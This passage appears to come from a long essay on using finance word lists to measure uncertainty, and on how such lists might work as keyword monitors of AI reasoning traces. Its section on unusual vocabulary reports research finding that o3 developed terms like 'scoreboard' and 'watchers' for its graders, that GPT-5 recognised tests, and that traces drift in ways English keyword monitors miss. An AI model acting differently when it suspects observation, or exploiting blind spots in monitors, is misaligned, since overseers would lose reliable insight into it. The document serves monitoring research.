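The first row shows the result that made the finance lists famous. With simple percentages, the finance score had a reliable relationship with returns, but the Harvard score did not. The effect was small. A report one standard deviation more negative on the finance list went with a four-day return about 0.11 percentage points lower, compared with about 0.06 points for the Harvard list. The whole regression, including its other variables, explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns.

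The second row complicates the lesson, because the two lists performed almost identically with term weighting. A word such as *tax* appears in nearly every 10-K, so weighting nearly eliminates its influence, and the rarer words that still count are more often negative in the ordinary sense. Weighting improved the Harvard score as much as two researchers' careful reading of the vocabulary did.

Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list, because weighting doesn't correct for words that indicate a company's industry. It may even make that problem worse. *Mine* appears in relatively few filings, so the discount for common words barely lowers its weight, although the logarithm limits the effect of a company repeating it hundreds of times.

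The other rows give more reason for caution. In management's discussion and analysis, where managers speak most freely, neither list worked with simple percentages. For the full reports, only the weighted scores stayed significant when Loughran and McDonald shortened the period by a day, and none did when they shortened it by two.

The finance list's advantage was smaller in other kinds of text. For 3,623 companies selling new shares, the correlation between negative words in the prospectus and the discount on the shares was 0.064 for the finance list and 0.042 for the Harvard list. For Dow Jones news stories from 1979 to 2007, the correlation with same-day returns was −0.044 for the finance list and −0.039 for the Harvard list. Both gaps favour the finance list, but the news results alone would hardly have suggested a serious problem with the Harvard list.

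A finance list can also fit some finance texts poorly. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, had a program learn positive and negative words from share-price reactions to 85,530 earnings calls, in which managers present results and take questions from analysts. The program's lists included only 18 positive and 30 negative words from the Loughran-McDonald lists. It didn't treat *against* as negative or *confident* as positive, as the older lists do. It rated *issue* very negative and *momentum* very positive, though neither word is on the older lists.

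The usual control variables alone explained 1.7% of the variation in returns around the calls. Adding these 48 shared words raised this to 5.4%, compared with 4.6% for words that only the program chose and 2.1% for words that only Loughran and McDonald chose. Most of the hand-picked list was therefore nearly useless for calls, but a small part of it worked very well. The program chose its words by how share prices reacted, so some of the words it rejected may be negative in meaning without being news to investors.

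### The same word a decade later

A word list can become a poor fit even within its own field, as the way words are used changes. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, tracked the Loughran-McDonald words through nearly 200,000 10-Ks and 6.4 million news articles from 1997 to 2018, and through earnings calls from 2003 to 2018. For each year and each kind of text, they trained a model that represents every word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They then scored each negative word by how close it was to the average negative word, minus how close it was to the average positive word, so a negative word used much like the positive ones gets a low score.

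In annual reports, the negative words became less negative over the period, relative to the same words in calls and news. The positive words did not change in this way. The share of negative words in the reports rose by 85%, and the share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words roughly doubled. A plain count of negative words would have overstated the increase in pessimism, because the words had become less negative as they became more common.

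Zheng and colleagues suspect that managers soften bad news with positive words. Managers have months to polish an annual report but must answer questions on a call immediately, and journalists have less reason to flatter the company. Growing fear of lawsuits could explain why the number of negative words rose. Only the words that still scored as strongly negative were significantly related to returns, later earnings and accounting fraud.

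The dates given for each word in the University of Notre Dame's dictionary do not solve this problem, because they record when the editors changed the list. A word's meaning can change while its entry stays the same.

### The same faults in reasoning traces

Using the finance uncertainty list on a model's reasoning would repeat the mistake of using the Harvard list on financial filings. *Indefinite* is on the finance list because an "indefinite" delay is a problem for a company, but in a calculus trace it is part of the term "indefinite integral". *Contingency* suggests a possible loss in a 10-K, but in statistics it refers to a type of table. *Depend* and *approximate* are common words in mathematics, and a model can use both without expressing any uncertainty.

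These words would do what *mine* did, and make the uncertainty score partly a record of the subject.

Words that look like plain hedges have the same weakness. The phrases in this table are invented, but a trace could easily contain phrases like them.

| Phrase in the trace | Word counted | What the phrase expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "heads is twice as likely as tails" | *likely* | A fact given in the problem |
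| "we may assume that n is even" | *may* | Permission to simplify a proof |
| "list the possible outcomes" | *possible* | A set of cases to count |
| "we could also use induction" | *could* | A choice between methods |
| "passengers wait ten minutes" | *wait* | An event in the problem |
| "there is no doubt that x = 3" | *doubt* | Confidence |

Nobody seems to have measured how often *likely* states a probability in a trace and how often it expresses doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, from expressions of confidence and doubt in four datasets for training models to follow instructions. Some uses strengthened a claim and some weakened it, but in three of the four datasets most were neutral or ambiguous. If reasoning traces are similar, most of what a hedge counter picks up could be irrelevant, a result not far from the 73.8%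 in finance.

Even a genuine hedge is vague. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood *possible* to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Counting hedges assigns the same amount of uncertainty to every one of these uses.

People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and models do something similar. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and changed only the social setting. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both ways. They studied answers rather than reasoning traces, but a monitor that compared traces from two products with different instructions would also risk mistaking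 hedging caused by the instructions for a difference in uncertainty.

*Wait* and *actually* pose a slightly different problem because their meaning depends on their position in the sentence. "Wait, that can't be right" interrupts the reasoning, and "Actually, the second case fails" reverses it. In the middle of a sentence, *wait* is more often an ordinary verb, and *actually* is often just emphasis, as in "the amount actually paid". A sensible rule would count these words only when they open a sentence. That rule would still miscount "Wait times average ten minutes", and no one appears to have tested how much it helps. It also can't separate real reconsideration from habit. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that hedging words often open sentences after the model's answer has settled.

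Some errors come from the way the program searches. If it searches for a string of letters rather than a whole word, it will find *possible* in *impossible*, which usually expresses certainty, as well as *certain* in *uncertain* and *may* in *dismay*. The Loughran-McDonald program avoids this by splitting the text into whole words first. Ulmer and colleagues searched for phrases as well as single words, so they subtracted the cases in which one expression contained another.

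They also subtracted negated forms, using a list they compiled by hand. A general rule is hard to write because negation can turn confidence into a hedge or a hedge into confidence. "Not certain" is a hedge, "no doubt" expresses confidence, and "not impossible" reduces certainty to a weak possibility. A list of common phrases is tedious to compile, but anyone can inspect it, and it handles these cases better than a rule that reverses every word after *not*.

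### Ordinary words in unusual senses

All these problems can arise when a model uses words as people do, but training can also give its reasoning traces a different vocabulary. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a trained model's reasoning with the reference answers to the same problems. The reasoning contained far more words such as *premise*, *reasoning* and *mentioned* than the answers did, although nobody had told the model which words to use. A word list built from finished answers would miss much of this language.

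Researchers at OpenAI found a more troubling case in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026). They studied o3, an earlier reasoning model, during a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In test scenarios, its traces increasingly used *watchers*, *scoreboard* and *aggregator* to refer to whatever might be observing or grading it. The words were rare early in this stage but became more frequent, and a larger share of their uses carried the new meaning.

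The negative words in annual reports took two decades to drift, while these words changed within part of one model's training. *Disclaim* and *illusions* sometimes appear in passages that are obviously garbled, but *scoreboard* looks normal, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to find such terms. A list from before the change would have left *scoreboard* out. Adding it afterwards would catch the new sense, but would also flag traces that use the word in its ordinary sense, such as those about basketball games.

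Names can also change meaning. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to others, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The OpenAI researchers suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their own five test scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". The Loughran-McDonald program deletes many names before it counts words. This is sensible for a 10-K, but in AI reasoning it would remove one of the clearest signs that a model suspects a test.

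Developers publish few traces from recent models, so it is hard to know how common such language is. *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain the same odd words as o3's traces, including *marinade*. It also cites Apollo Research, another evaluator, which found that about 0.55% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning of a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. An English word list would miss any doubts expressed in those passages.

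## How did finance researchers test the uncertainty list?

A researcher can test a word list by checking whether its score predicts a later event, such as a swing in the share price, or whether it agrees with the judgement of careful readers. A list can pass one test and fail the other. The word *at* helped Purda and Skillicorn predict fraud, although no reader would see it as a sign of fraud. A score could also match readers' judgement exactly but predict nothing if investors already knew how uncertain the company was.

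Most tests of the Loughran-McDonald uncertainty list are tests of prediction. The main comparisons with human readers concern other word lists.

### What the score predicted

In 2011 Loughran and McDonald tested the uncertainty list against five outcomes, using the same collection of 10-Ks as for the negative list. The table gives t-statistics for the first three outcomes and z-statistics, which are read the same way, for the last two.

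| Outcome | Simple percentage | Term weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over four days from filing | −4.13 | −4.04 |
| Unusual trading volume over the same days | 0.48 | 2.50 |
| Share-price volatility over the next year | 8.34 | 8.95 |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging accounting fraud | 1.42 | 2.43 |
| Disclosed weakness in accounting controls | −0.61 | 2.97 |

When the uncertainty score is a simple percentage of words, its regression coefficient for four-day returns is −42.0. The paper expresses returns in percent but the word share as a fraction, so one standard deviation of the score, 0.32 percentage points, enters the regression as 0.0032. A score one standard deviation higher was therefore associated with a four-day return 0.13 percentage points lower (−42.0 × 0.0032 = −0.13). For the finance negative list, the equivalent difference was 0.11 points.

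This is tiny compared with the standard deviation of these returns, which is 6.82 points. If returns followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average in uncertainty would have about a 51% chance of a below-average return, instead of 50%. The similar regressions for negative words explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns, and other variables such as company size probably accounted for most of that.

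Loughran and McDonald also checked whether an investor could have profited from the counts, though only for negative words. Each June from 1997 they bought shares in the fifth of companies with the fewest negative words and bet against the fifth with the most. After they adjusted for standard risk factors, the profits over the next year were not statistically significant with either the Harvard list or their own.

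The volatility result looks much stronger, but almost every list predicted volatility. With simple percentages, the t-statistic was 12.59 for negative words, 12.32 for strong modal words such as *always* and *must*, and 3.47 even for positive words. Returns were also 0.16 points lower for each standard deviation increase in strong modal words, a slightly larger difference than for uncertainty words. If words of certainty and words of doubt predict the same things, the uncertainty list probably doesn't measure doubt specifically.

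The regressions did not adjust for how volatile the shares had been before the filing, which may partly explain the result. Volatile shares tend to stay volatile, so the score may identify companies whose shares were already volatile. Loughran and McDonald also tested each list in a separate regression, because the scores were too closely correlated to use together. Their results therefore can't show whether uncertainty words add information beyond the negative words.

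The uncertainty list was significantly related to fraud and weak controls under term weighting, but simple percentages showed no reliable relationship with either. Term weighting gives very little influence to words that appear in nearly every filing, such as *may* and *could*, so the weighted results must come mostly from the rarer words on the list. The results also don't support the idea that writers hedge more when they have something to hide. Companies that faced fraud suits used slightly fewer weak modal words, a difference just short of significance (z = −1.94).

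These tables contain 70 regressions, one for each combination of seven lists, five outcomes and two weightings. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual 5% level, but 40 of the 70 are significant. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, although it could explain an isolated result such as the one for fraud suits.

Who wrote the text also affects what a word count predicts. Companies whose 10-Ks had more negative words later reported better earnings than analysts expected, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had found the opposite for negative words in news stories. Loughran and McDonald suggest that managers may use negative words to lower expectations, which journalists have no reason to do.

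### New shares and loans

When a private company plans to sell shares to the public for the first time, its first SEC filing is a Form S-1, which describes the business to potential investors. In *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language*, Loughran and McDonald (2013) found that companies with more uncertain text in this form had higher first-day returns. These companies also revised their offer prices by more, in either direction, and their shares were more volatile afterwards.

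Uncertain language went with lower returns after a 10-K but higher first-day returns here. The two results are compatible because a high first-day return means that the company sold its shares too cheaply, so uncertain language went with a worse result for the company in both cases. Investors presumably pay less for shares that they find hard to value, and the price rises once trading begins.

Fear of lawsuits could produce the same pattern. A company that expects trouble has reason to fill its form with warnings and to set a low price, since investors who have made money have little to sue over. The words would then predict the first-day return without influencing anyone's view of the company.

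Lenders' decisions provide similar evidence. *CEO Clarity* (Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes a study by Ertugrul and colleagues. In that study, companies whose 10-Ks were long and had a high share of uncertain and weak modal words accepted stricter loan terms and ran a greater risk of a later share price crash.

### Is it news, or just how the person talks?

A chief executive who often says *probably* may be worried about the company, or may always talk that way. Dzieliński and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls with their answers to analysts' questions. Several people have usually reviewed the prepared remarks, while the answers are at least partly improvised. The same person gives both on the same day, so the state of the business is the same.

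The researchers used 105,399 earnings calls from 2003 to 2015, with 6,056 chief executives who had each taken part in at least five. Uncertainty words made up 0.67% of the words in the executives' presentations and 0.79% of those in their answers. *Probably*, *could* and *believe* accounted for 35% of the uncertainty words in the answers. In one example, an analyst asks what share of a coin-grading company's revenue comes from gold coins, and the finance chief replies that it is "probably somewhere around 20%".

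Their model of the share of uncertainty words in executive *i*'s answers on call *t* is, in simplified form:

**Aᵢₜ = γᵢ + b₁Pᵢₜ + b₂Qᵢₜ + controls + eᵢₜ**

P is the share of uncertainty words in the executive's presentation, and Q is the share in the analysts' questions. The controls include recent earnings and share returns. The term γᵢ is the same on all of an executive's calls, so it represents that executive's habit. The remainder, eᵢₜ, is how much vaguer than expected the executive was on that call.

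Executives' habits alone explained 31% of the variation in their answers. With so many executives, chance would explain about 6%, so most of the 31% reflects real differences between them. The presentation and the questions explained only about another 5%. An executive one standard deviation clearer than average used fewer than half as many uncertainty words as one who was one standard deviation vaguer than average.

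When executives change jobs, they seem to take their way of answering questions with them, while the style of the script seems to stay with the company. In 1,578 cases where one chief executive replaced another, the old and new executives' shares of uncertainty words had a correlation of 0.46 in presentations but only 0.26 in answers. For 68 executives who moved between companies, their shares at the old and new companies had a correlation of 0.22 in presentations and 0.43 in answers. With only 68 movers, though, the gap between 0.22 and 0.43 could be partly chance.

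Executives' habitual vagueness had no significant relationship with share volatility, and companies with vague executives performed about as well as others on standard operating measures. Executives used more of the listed words during the financial crisis of 2008–09, but even then the differences between them within a single quarter were large.

Share prices moved more, up or down, after calls with executives who were habitually clear. The movement was 9 basis points larger for each standard deviation of clarity, about a fifth of the effect of moving up one step on a ten-step scale of earnings surprises. The remainder eᵢₜ, the unusual vagueness on one call, had no significant relationship with the size of the price movement or with trading volume.

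This result is disappointing because a monitor would want to use that remainder. However, the test measured whether investors reacted more strongly, not whether the company later got into trouble, so unusual vagueness could still be a warning that investors overlook.

In *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers*, Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser reported that markets respond less, and more slowly, to vague managers. The 2021 revision of *CEO Clarity*, a later version of the same research, also found the weaker response but no difference in how prices drifted over the following 60 days.

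Other researchers have applied personal baselines to speech. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Analysts notice when leaders say the future is um ah bright* describes a study that compared each manager's hesitations, such as *um* and *ah*, with that manager's usual speech, using more than 16,000 hours of earnings calls from 1,700 companies. Language models plausibly have verbal habits too. If so, a hedge count from a reasoning trace means little without a baseline for how often that model hedges on similar questions.

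### Comparing the count with careful readers

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, checked the Economic Policy Uncertainty index against human readers much more thoroughly. The index counts newspaper articles containing words about the economy, policy and uncertainty. The check took two years. The researchers trained teams of University of Chicago students with a 65-page guide and at least 100 practice articles each. The students then read 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012 and marked whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy.

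An index built from the students' labels closely followed the one built from keywords. Compared year by year over 1900–2010, the two had a correlation of 0.93, and compared quarter by quarter over 1985–2012, they had one of 0.86. The difference between the two indexes was unrelated to economic growth, which suggests that keyword errors were no more common in bad times than in good ones.

These correlations are evidence only about the policy words, because the students read only articles that already contained both an economy word and either *uncertain* or *uncertainty*. This restriction was sensible, since only 0.5% of newspaper articles meet it and most of a random sample would have been irrelevant. But the students never saw articles that expressed uncertainty only in other terms. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article saying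 "it remains unclear" whether the government will introduce a policy, which the keywords would miss.

The two indexes also share a factor, which can make them move together even when the students' and the computer's classifications change in opposite directions. Baker and colleagues calculated each index by multiplying the share of sampled articles judged to be about policy uncertainty by the rate at which all articles used the economy and uncertainty words. Suppose that this rate falls from 1% to 0.5% between two quarters, while the students' share falls from 50% to 45% and the computer's share rises from 40% to 55%. The human index then falls from 0.50% to 0.225%, and the computer index falls from 0.40% to 0.275%.

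The policy words were also not independent of the test, because Baker and colleagues tried about 32,000 combinations of policy terms and kept the one that made the fewest errors on the students' articles. They did not choose the words to match the index's movements over time, so the correlations are still partly an independent check.

Keith and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles in the audit data had labels from more than one reader. When two readers labelled the same article, they agreed 80% of the time. Readers marked about 43% of articles as positive, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51). The readers therefore achieved (0.80 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 60%, of the possible improvement over chance.

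Some of the disagreement seems to arise because some articles are ambiguous. Keith and colleagues had ten new readers label 37 of the articles. The new labels matched the old ones 70% of the time on articles where the first readers had been unanimous, and 50% of the time on the rest. However, the sample is small and the new readers had much shorter instructions. A word list can't match every reader's label when the readers disagree with one another.

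When Hartley (2025) rescored the audit article by article in *Narratives to Numbers*, the keywords performed much worse. The keywords identified only 45% of the articles that readers had marked as positive, compared with 82% for the best language model that Hartley trained on the readers' labels. They were wrong on about 40% of articles, whether the readers had been certain or unsure. In monthly data for 2006 to 2012, the keyword index had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human index. That comparison had only about ten articles per month, so individual mistakes had little chance to cancel out. A keyword count can therefore be useful for following a whole newspaper industry over decades but still be a poor guide to any one article, and a monitor that flags individual traces needs a count that works on single texts.

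Hartley also found that increases in the keyword index coincided with falls in share prices from 1900 to 1950. Indexes from a language model showed no such relationship, even though they agreed better with the readers. The relationship did appear when Hartley counted only articles with a negative tone, at least with the looser definitions of policy uncertainty. The keyword index probably had some of its predictive success because it measured alarm rather than uncertainty, although the indexes came from different newspaper archives, which complicates the comparison.

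Other evidence is more favorable to the keywords. Baker and colleagues replaced the policy words with terms such as *stock market* and kept the economy and uncertainty words. Their first attempt at this index had a correlation of 0.73 with the VIX, a measure that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a newspaper.

The closest test of the Loughran-McDonald lists against human judgment used the positive and negative lists, not the uncertainty list. For *Measuring News Sentiment* (2020), Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson had 15 research assistants at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rate 800 economic news articles from very negative to very positive. They asked the assistants to judge the writer's tone, not whether the economic news was good. The researchers then scored each article with each word list, subtracting the share of negative words from the share of positive words, and compared the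 resulting ranking with the assistants'.

The rank correlation with readers' rankings was 0.27 for the Harvard list and about 0.44 for the Loughran-McDonald list. The difference supports using a specialised list, but a list developed from online film reviews did about as well as the finance list. The film list had 6,786 words to the finance list's 2,707, so its size may have made up for its unsuitable origins. The best combination of lists, with a rule for negation, reached 0.49, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the readers' rankings unexplained. One error was to count *drop* as negative in an article that welcomed a "drop in mortgage rates".

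None of these readers rated a 10-K for uncertainty. Researchers could test the list fairly cheaply by paying people to rate a few hundred passages for uncertainty and comparing the ratings with the score. Without such a test, the claim that the 285 words measure uncertainty rests mainly on Loughran and McDonald's judgement in choosing them.

### Warnings written for lawyers

Companies sometimes add uncertainty words because the law requires a warning. Since the 2005 fiscal year, 10-Ks have had to include a Risk Factors section, which describes what could go wrong. Baker and colleagues note that its average length has grown steadily, perhaps because companies describe their risks in more detail.

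Suppose a company's report has 40,000 words, and 440 of them are uncertainty words, for a score of 1.1%. The company then adds 10,000 words of risk factors, of which 300 (3%) are uncertainty words. The score rises to 740 out of 50,000, or 1.48%. That is an increase of more than one standard deviation, although nothing about the business has changed. An AI developer could cause a similar jump by training a model to add caveats.

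The new rule alone probably didn't produce the 2011 results, which cover filings from before and after it. Loughran and McDonald compared companies that filed in the same quarter, then averaged the results over 60 quarters, so a change that affected every company at once should have had little influence. This method doesn't remove differences in legal caution between companies, and a company with a history of lawsuits may write longer warnings than an equally risky competitor. Removing exhibits doesn't help, because the risk factors are in the main body of the report.

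Earnings announcements suggest how large the effect of legal caution might be. In Dzieliński and colleagues' data, uncertainty words made up 1.22% of companies' earnings press releases, nearly twice their share of executives' prepared remarks. Both report the same kind of news, but press releases usually carry a standard legal notice about forward-looking statements, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Lawyers can also influence what executives say aloud. IR Impact's *Extreme language on earnings calls has positive result, study finds* quotes a researcher who advises that when strong words seem justified, executives should resist pressure from their legal departments to "dampen their language".

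Li's results suggest that companies add warnings when trouble appears, so a new warning can be informative even if a lawyer wrote it. Comparing each report with the previous year's should remove the warnings that never change. Loughran and McDonald scored these changes for their negative list and the Harvard list, but this did not improve the results. They suspect that much of the year-to-year change is random variation in a few common words.

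Baker and colleagues tried to avoid the length problem by using the order of the warnings. Companies generally list their most important risks first, so the researchers measured how much of the Risk Factors section a reader must get through before reaching a risk related to government policy. The average fell from 25.2% in fiscal year 2005 to 17.0% in 2013, which they took as evidence that policy risks had become more important to companies. But this measure also depends on length. If a policy risk stays on page 2 while the section grows from 8 pages to 12, its position moves from 25% to 17% even if the company's priorities haven't changed.

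## Do uncertainty words in a model's reasoning predict wrong answers?

Finance researchers had to choose an outcome, such as a swing in the share price, and argue that uncertainty should affect it. AI researchers have an easier task because they can check directly whether a model was right by using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers.

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken et al., 2025) is the fullest test of whether uncertainty words in a model's reasoning predict wrong answers on benchmarks. It used DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because their complete reasoning traces were available. Both models came out in early 2025 and are now several generations behind the best, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

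The models answered 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam covering many fields, and 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, which range from basic arithmetic to advanced algebra and geometry. Each model got about 9% of the exam questions and about 70% of the maths problems right. The models also stated their confidence in each answer, but on the exam this differed from the share of right answers by about 80 percentage points on average, so a signal that didn't depend on the model's own estimate would be useful.

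### Hedges from human writing

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues took a list of hedges from linguists' studies of how people write. It includes verbs such as *might* and *could*, adverbs such as *possibly* and *probably*, and phrases such as *it seems that*. They score each trace by the share of its sentences that contain at least one hedge. The list also includes *would*, *almost* and *essentially*, which often express no doubt in mathematics ("this would give x = 3").

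| Benchmark | Model | Correlation between hedging and a right answer | Chance that a wrong trace hedges more than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | 65% |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.14 | 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.10 | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.04 | 54% |

The correlations are from the paper, and the last is not statistically significant. The final column is calculated from them and each model's accuracy, assuming that hedging rates roughly follow a bell curve. The column is useful because a correlation shrinks when one of the two outcomes is rare, as right answers are on Humanity's Last Exam. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was less than half as large on the exam as on the maths problems, but the advantage over a coin toss (50%) was two-thirds as large, at 10 percentage points compared with 15.

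All four correlations are in the expected direction, but even the strongest, −0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right. A monitor that ranked individual traces by hedging would therefore make many mistakes.

Hedging differed more between the benchmarks. The median trace had a hedge in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. The models hedged more on harder material, so hedges may indicate hard questions rather than wrong answers.

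### Words picked by their results

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also used the data to select words. They took every word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each combination of model and benchmark, and divided the accuracy of the traces containing the word by the accuracy of all traces. A ratio of 1 means that traces containing the word were as accurate as traces overall. They called words with a ratio below 1 in all four combinations "harmful".

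*Guess* had an average relative accuracy of 0.67 and *stuck* had 0.70, but the results differed widely between models. On Omni-MATH, the relative accuracy for *guess* was 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.80 for Claude. When the trace contained *guess*, DeepSeek-R1's answers were right about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall, while Claude's were right about 55% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, there were so few right answers that the estimates are very rough. Claude's relative accuracy for *stuck* was 0.81 ± 0.32, which is consistent with no effect.

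The 25 most harmful words include only four from the linguists' hedge list: *likely*, *probably*, *possibly* and *often*. The full list of more than 100 harmful words doesn't include *might*, *may* or *perhaps*. It does include *could*, which only weakly predicts errors (relative accuracy 0.91). This may be partly because the method records only whether a word appears, and most long traces probably contain *might* at least once. Still, the result is a problem for monitors that simply count hedges, because the most common hedges contribute most to the count and were among the least informative here.

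### A five-word rule

The simplest monitor in the paper marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five most harmful words, which are *complexity*, *guess*, *stuck*, *hard* and *involved*. None of these is on the hedge list.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues scored the rule with the *Matthews correlation*, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, here whether the rule flagged an answer and whether the answer was wrong. It is 1 for a perfect rule, 0 for a rule no better than chance, and −1 for a rule that is always mistaken. The formula is

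**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]**

where TP is the number of wrong answers flagged, TN the number of right answers passed, FP the number of right answers flagged and FN the number of wrong answers passed.

The Omni-MATH test used 517 wrong and 517 right answers. The rule flagged 317 of the wrong ones and 160 of the right ones, so the score is

(317 × 357 − 160 × 200) ÷ √(477 × 517 × 557 × 517) = 0.305.

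On Humanity's Last Exam it flagged 46 of 70 wrong answers and 31 of 70 right ones, for a score of 0.215. With only 140 answers, the true score could plausibly lie between about 0.06 and 0.37. A small neural network that used all 25 words did only slightly better, at 0.354 and 0.229.

Two features of the test probably make the rule look better than it is. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of traces to choose the words, so they may have chosen them using the same answers they tested on. The test sets also had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, unlike the benchmarks. At the models' actual accuracy on Omni-MATH, about 55% of flagged answers would be right, compared with 81% of unflagged ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, only about 14% of unflagged answers would be right. The rule could help decide which answers to check first, but it would be a poor reason to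 accept or reject one.

### A fairer comparison with stated confidence

The five words easily outscored self-reported confidence, which got only 0.085 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.065 on Omni-MATH, but the comparison used a weak form of the confidence method. The paper's discussion describes this method as a threshold on confidence, but according to the appendix, the researchers marked answers right or wrong at random, with the odds weighted by the model's stated confidence. The models were nearly always very confident, so this method marked only one of the 140 exam answers as wrong.

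Suppose a model states 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. A threshold at 93% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. The weighted coin would be nearly useless, because it would mark as wrong only 10% of the wrong answers, along with 5% of the right ones.

*SELFDOUBT* ranks answers by stated confidence instead, which avoids this problem. It covers seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It scores each method by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. The last column of the earlier table estimates the same quantity. The average AUROC was 0.75 for the ratio of hedging to checking phrases, 0.75 for stated confidence and 0.70 for trace length. Hedging and stated confidence together reached 0.79. The wording of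 the reasoning therefore predicted wrong answers about as well as asking the model for its confidence, and it added some information that the stated confidence lacked.

When a trace contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Traces without hedges made up a quarter of the total, but the share varied by model, from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4% for Qwen3 4B and under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had only summaries of the traces for the three commercial models, including Claude and Gemini, and a summary may leave out hedges.

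The researchers then examined the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong, and judged that only eight were real mistakes. This would raise the accuracy of unhedged answers from 96% to 99.4%. However, they didn't examine the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may be wrong, so 96% is the safer figure.

### Words that mark a topic

The 25 most harmful words include *positions*, *four* and *per*, which have no obvious connection to doubt. They may indicate a type of problem, as *mine* indicated an industry in company reports.

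The accuracy figures for each branch of mathematics support this explanation. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which includes counting the ways to arrange objects. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of these problems right and Claude got 55%. Dividing by each model's overall accuracy on Omni-MATH gives 0.80 in both cases. A word that appeared in every discrete mathematics problem and nowhere else would therefore have a relative accuracy of 0.80, even if it was unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The relative accuracy figures for *position* and its plural were 0.80 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Claude. The close match may be partly luck, but *positions* looks like a word from seating and arrangement puzzles.

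Vanhoyweghen and colleagues recognise this problem for the words that went with right answers. Most were mathematical terms such as *equation* and *substitute*, which they attribute to the models' better performance on the exam's mathematics questions. The same caution should apply to the harmful words. A simple check would be to calculate relative accuracy separately within each branch of mathematics, much as finance studies adjust for industry.

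A monitor that included *positions* might still work well on a similar mixture of problems. It would fail if people started asking different questions, or if a new model became good at arrangement puzzles. The five-word rule is less vulnerable to these changes because *guess* and *stuck* plausibly describe how the work is going, whatever the topic.

### Longer traces contain more words

A longer trace is more likely to contain any given word. Longer traces were also less accurate on Omni-MATH, by about 6 percentage points per additional 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and about 3 for Claude. Almost any word could therefore appear to predict wrong answers on that benchmark.

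For example, suppose that a meaningless word turns up at random once in every 5,000 words. It will appear in about 18% of 1,000-word traces and 86% of 10,000-word traces. If there are equal numbers of each, and the short traces are right 80% of the time and the long ones 53%, average accuracy is 66.5%. Accuracy among the traces that contain the word is

(0.18 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.53) ÷ (0.18 + 0.86) ≈ 58%,

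which gives a relative accuracy of about 0.87. Many words on the full harmful list have values near or above this. The list even includes *an*, *on* and *be*, which are presumably missing only from very short traces.

Length would also explain why more than 100 words were harmful in all four combinations, while only one, *so*, was beneficial in all four, probably by chance. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude from this imbalance that wrong answers are easier to predict than right ones. On Omni-MATH, at least, the imbalance could arise even if right and wrong answers were equally easy to predict.

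Their strongest evidence against this explanation is that length was the least useful feature in their neural networks, and adding it to the 25 words made the predictions worse. If the words predicted errors only because they reflected length, length itself should have predicted errors at least as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy had no visible relationship with length, yet the words still predicted errors to some extent. Adding length to the words is a weak test, however, because a network can already roughly estimate a trace's length from which of the 25 words appear in it. Length probably exaggerates each word's association with errors, but it is unlikely to explain the association for *guess* or *stuck*.

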